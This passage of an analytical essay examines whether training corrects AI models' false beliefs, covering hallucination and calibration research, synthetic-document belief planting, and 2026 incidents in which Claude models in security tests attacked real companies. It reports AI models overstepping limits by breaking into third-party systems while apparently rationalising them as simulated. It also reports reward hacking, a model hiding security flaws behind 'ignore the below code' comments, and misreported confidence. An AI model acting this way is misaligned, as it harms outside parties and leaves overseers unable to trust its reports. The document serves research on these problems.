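The difference is the total variation distance between the distributions of the robot's memory at the junction in the two buildings. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The robot must therefore remember something that usually distinguishes the buildings. If the robot were allowed to score 0.3 below the best score, the theorem would no longer require any difference.

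An agent need not distinguish between domains that call for the same actions, however much the domains differ. Yamin and colleagues call two domains control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, for every goal and in every state. For a coding agent whose goals are all about passing tests, a workplace where an engineer reads the logs is control-equivalent to one where a filter reads them. The agent's memory need not record which workplace it is in, even if its history contains that information. An agent may also fail to distinguish domains that are not control-equivalent if some action is good enough in both. If a third corridor at the junction leads to the destination almost as quickly in either building, the robot can always take it without learning which building it is in.

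A second theorem gives conditions under which someone could decode an approximate model of the environment from the agent's memory. The memory must contain enough information to predict the value of every action for a set of probe goals, each of which tests a prediction about the next state. This includes actions the agent never takes, so the condition is demanding for an agent that learns from its own history, and the agent with two options would not meet it. If the probe goals test only coarse differences, the decoded model is guaranteed to be right only about those differences.

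### The same dispute about perception

Cognitive scientists have a similar disagreement about evolution. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, so it might favour useful perceptions over true ones. Chetan Prakash, Kyle Stephens, Donald Hoffman and colleagues defended this view with a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They compare two strategies. An animal with the truth strategy perceives the most probable state of the world and acts on that state's payoff. An animal with the fitness strategy picks the option with the highest expected payoff.

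Suppose an animal can choose between two territories. The first reliably provides 5 units of food. The second has a 40% chance of being barren, a 30% chance of containing a lake and a 30% chance of containing a wood, and either a lake or a wood would provide 10 units. An animal using the truth strategy perceives the second territory as barren, because that is its most probable state, and chooses the first for 5 units. An animal using the fitness strategy expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 units from the second territory and chooses that one.

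Prakash and colleagues prove that if payoffs and prior probabilities are random, the fitness strategy strictly beats the truth strategy with a probability of at least (|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1), where |X| is the number of different perceptions the animal can have. This minimum is 78% for 10 perceptions and 98% for 100.

The example suggests that the theorem proves less than its name implies. The truth strategy loses because it throws away its uncertainty. An animal that kept all three probabilities would also calculate 6 units and choose just as well, and the fitness strategy needs correct probabilities to get its average right. But the fitness strategy can store the number 6 and discard the information about lakes and woods, much as MuZero's internal state can leave out whatever does not affect value. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a single aim doesn't require a full picture of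 the world than that selection favours false pictures.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, by Marlene Berke, Robert Walter-Terrill, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Brian Scholl (2022), examines how changing goals affect the accuracy of perception. A person may want a stick as kindling at one moment and as a weapon at the next, but the stick looks the same either way, so the same perception has to serve both goals. In evolutionary simulations, the fittest perceptual systems represented the world more truthfully as the number of independent goals increased, and the difference between useful and truthful perception disappeared.

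Suppose a stick can be dry or damp, heavy or light, and straight or bent, which gives eight kinds of stick. Someone who only makes fires needs just two perceptions, "good" and "bad", but someone who also needs weapons and tent poles has to distinguish all eight kinds. If the sticks also differ in colour and no goal depends on colour, the person can be blind to it, or see it wrongly, however many goals they have.

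The simulations assume a perceptual system that cannot adapt to the current goal. A system with separate machinery for each goal could keep a crude picture in each. A language model is somewhere in between, because it uses the same parameters for every task but can process the same text differently depending on the prompt. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't need that assumption, because it combines the agent's choices across all its goals, whatever machinery produced them.

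### Whether an agent uses the ability it has

The theorems show that varied goals force an agent to be accurate about whatever those goals depend on, but not that this accuracy spreads further. Any argument that it does has to rely on the agent using the same reasoning for its other beliefs. Reasoning clearly transfers to some extent. In the experiments with the key and the hammer, a model learned to switch tools under a rule even though it had never tried the hammer under that rule during training.

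Consistency with other beliefs corrects an error mainly when the error affects something that training scores, and in that case the error already reduces reward. *AGI Ruin* contains an analogy, used there for a different point, that could support a stronger claim. Suppose developers train a system on arithmetic until it has learned the general principles, and then try to make it say that 222 + 222 = 555. Yudkowsky expects the exception to break down on unfamiliar problems. This is plausible for arithmetic, where the false sum conflicts with countless other sums that the system has to get right. But the belief that a filter reads the logs conflicts with hardly anything, so an agent can reason flawlessly about libraries and tests for years without meeting a contradiction.

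An agent that reasons well could still correct the belief using direct evidence, such as a comment that an engineer left in a file, but the result depends on how confident it was to begin with. Suppose pretraining left it 95% confident that a filter reads the logs, and the comment is three times as likely if an engineer reads them. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in the filter should fall only to 86%, so it would still believe something false despite reasoning perfectly. It would need three independent clues of this strength before it considered an engineer more likely than a filter. In a domain with feedback, training would also have corrected its initial confidence.

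The agent also has to ask the question. Yudkowsky cites the Moon landings as an example of how far human abilities extended beyond the conditions in which they evolved, and the landings are good evidence that general reasoning can reach the truth about things that selection never tested. But people with much the same brains, and so much the same ability, held false beliefs about the Moon for tens of thousands of years. Their beliefs improved when some of them carefully measured the Moon's motion and checked predictions against what they saw, and the engineers who built the rockets had many failures to learn from.

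A trained agent may have even less reason to use its ability. Thinking about who reads the logs lengthens its chain of thought without raising its score, so a reward that penalises long answers would discourage it. But training on varied tasks might create a general habit of checking assumptions, which could correct many beliefs that no task depends on. The evidence for such a habit is mixed. In the information-gathering experiments in the first section, reward rose but the models got little better at updating their beliefs. At least one language model judged evidence about its own surroundings well only when it considered that evidence out of context.

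Shared reasoning should therefore improve accuracy most for beliefs that resemble scored ones and for which the agent regularly sees clear evidence. It should help least when evidence is thin, pretraining supplied a confident wrong answer, and no task prompts the agent to check. In that case, a capable agent may answer correctly when someone lays out the clues and asks who reads its logs, but still act afterward as though a filter processes them.

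## Rare facts and confidence in language models

A person's birthday is an extreme example of a fact for which a language model has little evidence. The training text may mention it once or never, and a model cannot work it out from other facts. A model that lacks the date often makes one up, and researchers call this kind of plausible falsehood a hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one member, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

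Training could still teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Whether it does so depends on what the score rewards.

### Facts that appear only once

Training text is full of specific dates. Researchers have proved that a language model that learns to match its training text will produce false statements even if every sentence in that text is true.

The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test. We count a statement as accepted if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The theorem is then:

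share of false statements written ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than |E|, since every person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the probability that they really have in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up half of the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, though the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model rejects a true statement, it gives it very little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability must go to other statements that the model rejects, and nearly all of those are false.

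For birthdays, the error rate on the test depends on how many people the training text leaves out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the people the text mentions only once. Suppose the text contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Ana, three about Ben, and one each about Cora, Dov and Eli. Three of the ten are the only mention of someone, so about 30% of new statements should concern people the text never mentions. The model can memorise Cora's birthday, but it can only guess the birthdays of people the text leaves out. If it keeps writing birthdays as often as people do, about 30% of them will be guesses, each with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

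Ten statements are too few for a guarantee. For N statements, the theorem gives a limit that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

share of false answers ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of statements that are the only mention of a fact, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If the text has 100 million statements about birthdays and 20 million of them are the only mention of someone's date, the lower limit on the rate of false answers is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or about 18% − δ. This limit is nearly exact, because a method in the same paper makes δ zero and gives false answers at most 20.1% of the time.

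A model can escape the limit if δ is large, for example by answering "I don't know" about everyone absent from its training data. But minimizing prediction loss pushes δ toward zero, because if a model gives the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to invent birthdays, and only later training can stop this.

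The theorem concerns gaps in the training text and assumes that the text contains no falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory did not define truth separately from the documents, so a model that repeated a false document would not count as hallucinating. Mistakes that many documents share, like the consistent false rules in Krestnikov's experiments, are additional to the errors the theorem describes.

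### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever there is any chance of being right. Even a blind guess at Frida's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the OpenAI and Georgia Tech team reviewed used this kind of grading. Developers use such benchmarks to choose between models and training methods, and they often use the same right-or-wrong score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

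The team proposes subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model so in the question. The average score for an answer is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. With a 60% chance, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

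In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with penalties for wrong answers. The models abstained more often when the penalty was larger, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

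One simple safeguard has the model answer twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. In tests under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard improved the score of every model tested at every penalty.

### Stated confidence under two rewards

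A model may also say how sure it is. Its stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. A right-or-wrong reward does not depend on the stated confidence. If a model gives the same answer twice, once with 99% confidence and once with 40%, both attempts receive the same reward, so training reinforces both equally. A model's error about its own reliability is therefore score-neutral, as long as it doesn't change the answers.

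Pretraining scores the probability that the model gives to each token, which is related to the confidence it states. GPT-4's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. But a token probability is different from a number that the model writes to describe its own confidence. The training text contains many statements of how sure people were, but almost nothing about how often this particular model is right.

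Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the reward depend on stated confidence. They subtracted a Brier penalty, the squared difference between the confidence *q* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = *o* − (*q* − *o*)²

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. Under a squared-error penalty, stating 100% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.6, while stating 40% gives 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. The average penalty is always smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance.

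The best policy is still to give the answer most likely to be right, even though a model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with zero confidence. If the model's stated confidence matches its chance *p* of being right, its average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*. A logarithmic penalty, another common choice, can make a deliberately wrong answer the better policy. Under that penalty, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, earns −0.27 on average, while a deliberately wrong one given with zero confidence earns 0. In a small guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. This did not happen when Damani and colleagues trained with the same penalty on real questions, so the problem may matter only when most answers are very uncertain.

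The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One set of models trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. Another set trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The researchers asked models with the right-or-wrong reward to state their confidence only after training. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. "Other questions" are six different test sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

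| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
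| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as the model's answers improved, but its confidence stayed too high. Nearly all of its stated confidences were between 90% and 100%. A model that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, which here is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. The same calculation for the other questions gives 1 − 0.539 = 0.46, which also matches the table.

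Adding the Brier penalty to the same training made stated confidence far more accurate and barely reduced accuracy on the trained task. This is close to a direct test of the argument about task reward, because the penalty extended the reward to a belief it had not reached, and training corrected that belief. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from the prompt, which asked the model to reason about its uncertainty. The same prompt lowered the right-or-wrong model's calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while the Brier model's error was 0.09 even without that reasoning.

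The correction also spread to obscure facts, although the HotpotQA training questions always came with paragraphs to read. On SimpleQA, calibration error was 0.81 before training, 0.88 after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.34 after training with the Brier reward. Accuracy stayed between 12% and 14% throughout, so the Brier model's lower calibration error did not come from more correct answers. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, both trained models answered incorrectly, the right-or-wrong model with 100% confidence and the Brier model with 25%.

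Some of this improvement may be general caution. On CommonsenseQA, where every model was right about 90% of the time, the Brier model's calibration error was 0.30 and the right-or-wrong model's was 0.09. A model that is right 91% of the time can't be overconfident by 30 points on average, so the Brier model must mostly have been underconfident. But its confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across the six other test sets, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one averaged 0.68 for the Brier model and 0.50, which is no better than guessing, for the right-or-wrong model.

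In experiments by Damani and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward did not correct overconfidence in any model, but clearly worsened it only in the Qwen2.5 models. When they repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other open models, this reward left calibration error on other questions almost unchanged, at 0.48 before and after for OLMo-2, and 0.28 before and 0.29 after for Qwen3-8B. The Brier reward reduced it to 0.20 and 0.17. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. We would expect this variation between models if confidence drifts when the score does not depend on it.

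### Results from 2026

Other researchers have found that training can push models toward overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose as it was trained on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, and a measure of its miscalibration on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss of calibration and traces it to the training objective. Changing the objective prevented the loss in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and accuracy was as good as or better than with ordinary training. If the objective does cause the loss, training is distorting the models' confidence rather than leaving it to drift.

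*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026) describes reasoning models trained with right-or-wrong rewards as systematically overconfident. Its method replaces the model's written confidence score with a separate readout that training can adjust directly. This improved accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming.

The reward used in training can also make a model's confidence inaccurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares a range of rewards, some of which give higher scores for overconfidence and some for underconfidence. The trained models tended to show whichever bias their reward favoured.

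Commercial developers now train against hallucination more directly. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, reducing hallucination was a core training objective for that model. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Greater knowledge doesn't guarantee less hallucination. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, but when it didn't know the answer, it gave a false one 86% of the time. Hallucination rates over all responses are much lower, because a model knows the answer to most of what people ask. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported rates of up to about 11% without web browsing and 6% with it.

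### Ignorance, false belief and misreporting

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has a false belief. The model may be ignorant, with no internal state that favours one answer. It may also misreport, which here means that its words don't match its internal state, whether or not it intends to deceive.

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which suggests that it lacked the information rather than held a false belief. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that a model has no stable belief about it. The theorem about rare facts also describes a lack of information, since the model has none about Frida and spreads its probability over the days of the year. A stable false belief is more likely where the training text repeats a falsehood or where researchers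 have deliberately inserted one.

Overconfidence is harder to classify because a model that claims to be certain may have a false belief about its own reliability, or it may write "100%" without representing its reliability at all. On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on the measure above. The average probability of the tokens in its answers scored 0.72. The model therefore had some information about which answers were likely to be wrong and did not report it, which is evidence of misreporting. On SimpleQA, token probability scored only 0.42, slightly worse than chance, so for obscure facts this measure gives no evidence that the model had such information.

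The tests with penalties come closer to measuring a belief, because they show what models do when the best choice depends on their confidence. All four commercial models answered too often even after reading the penalty for a wrong answer. They may overestimate their own knowledge, but a habit of answering every question, learned from right-or-wrong grading, would produce the same scores.

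## False facts planted in language models

A model that invents a stranger's birthday may have no belief about the date, so its mistake is weak evidence of how training affects a firm false belief. Researchers can create such a belief on purpose. They choose a false claim, train a model until it answers as though the claim were true, and then challenge it. Because they know what the model believed before and when that changed, they can also check whether more training restores the true belief.

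### How to plant a claim

The main method is synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on invented documents that treat a claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe a version developed at Anthropic. One of their false claims is that bakers should heat the oven to 450°F for a cake, when the usual advice is 350°F. The method has four steps:

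1. The researchers write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and summarise it in a set of key facts.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles. It then thinks of specific documents of each kind and writes them.
3. The language model revises every document to make it more realistic and to remove anything that contradicts the universe context.
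4. The researchers train the target model to predict the documents, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

A typical run trains the model on 40,000 invented documents. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues report that each document is about 500 tokens long, for a total of 20 million tokens, and that the process costs about $80 per claim. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and began each invented document with a short tag that the model read but did not learn to predict. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

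Training rewards the false belief while it is being planted, because predicting a baking temperature of 450°F makes the model more accurate on the documents. Random web pages rarely mention cakes, so almost nothing in training corrects the error.

### Which claims took hold

Wang and colleagues planted twelve false claims, mostly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and repeated the tests on three other models. Four claims concerned events after the model's training data ended. One of these replaced the real $500 billion Stargate AI project with a $5 billion project called Gateway. Four concerned earlier events, for example that a judge upheld Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, when she had struck it down. The last four were egregiously false, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square.

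The trained models usually gave the planted answer to multiple-choice and open questions. In a harder test, they saw descriptions of the true and false universes together and were asked which was more likely. In this test, their belief was weaker for less plausible claims. Haiku used the planted cube law to solve a physics problem, but rejected it when shown both descriptions.

A model may act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. Wang and colleagues planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When they instructed the model to hide security flaws in its programs, it sometimes wrote such comments, although it almost always recognised the claim as false when it compared the true and false versions. Stating the claim in the prompt produced the same behaviour, so planting wasn't necessary.

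Slocum and colleagues planted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They added a category of subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Their indirect tests never stated the claim. For a claim about cake, they asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. Synthetic documents and a persuasive prompt both changed the model's answers to indirect questions, while directly editing selected parameters mostly failed. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version, and the researchers excluded unclear answers from the results.

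The two successful methods, prompting and training on documents, differed in how well the planted beliefs survived a challenge. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In others, they asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Models trained on documents kept most of their planted beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model, but they held the egregious claims much less firmly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make prompts more convincing by training a model on documents while the prompt stated the matching fact. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave up the beliefs under repeated objections, unlike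 models trained on a single claim. Those models were trained on 10,000 documents per claim, compared with 200 to 500 for the prompt method, which may explain some of the difference.

Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions. Letting it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript it recalled that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F. In model families from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models held planted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. These results count against the hope that general reasoning will correct false beliefs that task reward misses. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models no incentive to criticise their own deeply held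 beliefs. If so, a model that learned to criticise them might do better.

### Planted claims inside the model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using these activations, then apply it to the planted claim. In both studies, probes trained on unrelated facts usually classified the planted version as true and the original as false, except for the most egregious claims in the second study.

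A probe classifying a planted falsehood as true is weak evidence that the model firmly believes it, because a persuasive prompt had the same effect on the probes, and prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a model with 8 billion parameters, and added 20 topics with no planted claims. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Such a probe can learn to use any feature that planted falsehoods share and true statements lack.

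The probe caught most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed every false claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. It classified them as ordinary knowledge. The model may still have believed the claims that the probe caught, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web pages do, and the probe may have responded to those words.

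### Why some claims resist

The argument about task reward suggests one reason why the cube law of gravity is hard to plant. Orbits, tides and many textbook problems depend on the square law, and training has scored the model on many of them. By the same argument, a false claim about a judge's ruling on a pay package should be easier to plant, because little else depends on the ruling.

Every claim received the same number of documents, so the number cannot explain the difference, though it does affect how firmly a model believes a claim. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and belief in egregious claims kept growing beyond that. With the total fixed at 40,000, making the documents more varied had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on indirect tests. Attributing the claim to famous institutions or to nobody made little difference.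 Even a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened belief only in the egregious claims.

A claim's prior plausibility is a stronger competing explanation. Before planting the false claims, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims in how well planting worked.

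The two explanations overlap, because a fact with many scored consequences will usually also seem more certain to the model. The claim about ignored code comments helps separate them. Hardly anything else depends on whether reviewers skip such code, yet the model rejected the claim on reflection, and the claim behaved like an egregious one in other ways. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in the claim on open questions fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in more plausible claims was unaffected. So a claim can be hard to plant simply because it is implausible. A better test would use claims that seem equally unlikely to the model but differ in how much else depends on them.

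Connections between beliefs may also be too loose to correct many errors. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to check whether a planted claim changed related beliefs. For example, a model that believes astronomers found a new planet in 2025 should expect new astronomy textbooks in 2026. A 3-billion-parameter model changed its related beliefs as expected, but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model left unrelated beliefs mostly alone, but its related beliefs did not always change as expected, so a planted falsehood can coexist with beliefs that make sense only if it is false.

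### Whether further training removes a planted belief

If the argument about task reward is right, later training will reliably correct a planted belief only if the belief lowers the score. Wang and colleagues took models with planted false claims, trained them further on transcripts of mathematical reasoning, and found no decrease in belief. We would expect this, since a false belief about cake recipes, for example, doesn't make a model worse at mathematics. But they didn't train the models on any tasks where the false claims mattered, so the result cannot show that such training would have corrected them.

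Facts inserted by direct editing seem more fragile. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models kept about 80% of their original knowledge through further training on several kinds of task, but less of the edited knowledge. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that edits tended to survive when the new answer was a common word such as "piano". Models sometimes forgot an edit without returning to the original answer, so the error was not corrected. One model whose answer had been changed from "Paris" to "Philadelphia" said "London" after further training.

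Chauhan and colleagues come closest to a direct test, although they planted misreadings of instructions and used worked examples instead of synthetic documents. The first section described how the misreading of "at most *n*" as "fewer than *n*" fared under a correct answer key and a faulty one. A third condition left the topic out of training. The table compares that condition with the correct-key condition after three rounds, in two runs with heavy planting and two with light planting. Each cell gives the percentages of samples with the correct reading, the misreading and some other answer.

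| Planting | Before training | Topic left out | Correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, run 1 | 3 / 92 / 6 | 2 / 91 / 7 | 58 / 26 / 15 |
| Heavy, run 2 | 3 / 91 / 6 | 2 / 91 / 7 | 28 / 58 / 14 |
| Light, run 1 | 5 / 75 / 20 | 4 / 61 / 34 | 23 / 61 / 16 |
| Light, run 2 | 5 / 75 / 20 | 4 / 71 / 26 | 29 / 55 / 16 |

The correct reading became more common only when training scored it against a correct key. In the lightly planted runs that left the topic out, the misreading also became less common, but other wrong answers replaced it. Counting only the misreading would have made this look like a partial correction. After three more rounds with the correct key, the first heavily planted run gave 88% correct readings and 3% misreadings. The evidence is limited to one small model and to a key from a copy known to be free of the error.

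The correction also introduced a new mistake. A corrected model asked how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 9 are at most 7 might answer three, because it also counted the 9. After three rounds, the models counted too many numbers in 18% to 38% of samples where the list didn't include the limit (here, 7), although the old misreading gives the right answer for such lists. The models wrote their own training tasks, which exposed the old error and let training fix it, but only 4 of 10,924 relevant tasks had a list without the limit and could expose the new one.

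In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) combined synthetic documents with reinforcement learning to study reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. A model that learns to do this can become misaligned in other ways. They hoped to prevent this wider misalignment by first training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find loopholes. The model then expressed this view far more often, even in debates. Next, they trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, where it could earn reward by cheating.

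The planted view did not have the intended effect. On a scale of misalignment, models with planted documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, while models without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A prompt during reinforcement learning that called reward hacking acceptable did prevent the wider misalignment. In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views influenced what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that planting can create new associations but does not easily override existing ones.

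The main comparison measures misalignment, so it doesn't show whether the planted view faded. Reinforcement learning also didn't push against the view, since models trained on the documents learned to cheat faster and the view probably raised their reward. The result does cast doubt on the tests of belief, because a model can pass all of them and still learn from later training as though it held a different view.

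A full test would plant several facts with synthetic documents, run ordinary reinforcement learning in which only some of those facts affect reward, and measure the model's belief in each one at intervals. None of these experiments does all of this. Most of the evidence on whether facts planted with documents persist is the result from mathematics training.

### Planted and natural beliefs

Researchers usually plant a false belief after pretraining and post-training, whereas a natural false belief in a finished model has persisted through both. A planted belief therefore shows that a model can hold and defend such a belief, but not that ordinary training would have produced it or left it in place.

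Planted beliefs also come from unusually concentrated evidence. A model may get 20 million tokens that all support one claim, while its natural beliefs about its own circumstances may rest on a few scattered hints. Even with web pages mixed in, Slocum and colleagues' models mentioned planted topics somewhat more often than the original model did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the opposite problem with planted beliefs about what graders reward. In early trials, models stated the planted belief when asked but often failed to use it in tasks, so the researchers removed the tag and the web pages. How widely a model applies a planted belief therefore depends partly on the training setup. The documents' artificial style seems to matter less, since Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models true recent news about as well as real articles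 of the same total length.

Chauhan and colleagues studied natural errors alongside planted ones. Besides the false belief about rounding in Python described in the first section, their model had one about dividing negative numbers, which led to the wrong answer in 41% of samples before training. Both natural errors were less common than the planted misreadings, which started at between 75% and 100%. When the answer key came from running the programs, both natural errors fell to between 4% and 19% after three rounds. The model already gave the right answer some of the time, so training had correct attempts to reinforce, whereas heavy planting had nearly eliminated them. Experiments with planted beliefs may therefore overstate how hard it is to correct a natural error that lowers the score. For errors that don't affect the score, they could understate the difficulty, if planted beliefs fade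 as easily as directly edited facts do.

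## Whether the environment is real or simulated

Language models also form false beliefs that researchers did not plant, including about whether the systems they are working on are real or simulated. In 2026, several Claude models taking security tests reached the real internet and attacked real organisations, usually while describing their targets as simulated or as part of the test. Anthropic first attributed the attacks to the models' false beliefs, but withdrew that explanation six weeks later.

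### Four attacks during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In each test, the model had to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompt set no limits on where to look, and the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

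One of the models, Mythos 5, published harmful software on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model lost its assigned target when the test environment shut the target down. The model searched for it elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, but eventually recognised the company as real and stopped. Opus 4.7, an older model, mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name and attacked it in four runs.

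In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task, but the command didn't work. During the incident, it also broke into a third party's machine.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic said that the models had acted on a false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and called this belief arguably reasonable. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the claim that Mythos 5 believed its upload was part of a simulation. On this account, the models would have behaved well if their beliefs had been accurate, so the main remedy is a better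 test environment.

The claim rested mostly on the models' chain of thought. Outside critics objected that written reasoning leaves out much of what determines a model's actions. They also suspected Mythos 5 of rationalising. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the software would be wrong if the registry were real. It then decided that the registry was simulated, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026, which was the correct year.

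One critic asked whether Anthropic had examined the model's activations, or had tested whether inserting the thought that the world was real would stop the attack. Another thought it unhelpful to ask what the model believed, because it might produce whatever reasoning let it look well behaved while finishing the task. A third argued that if the models were merely confused, a reliable signal that they had reached the public internet should be enough to stop them.

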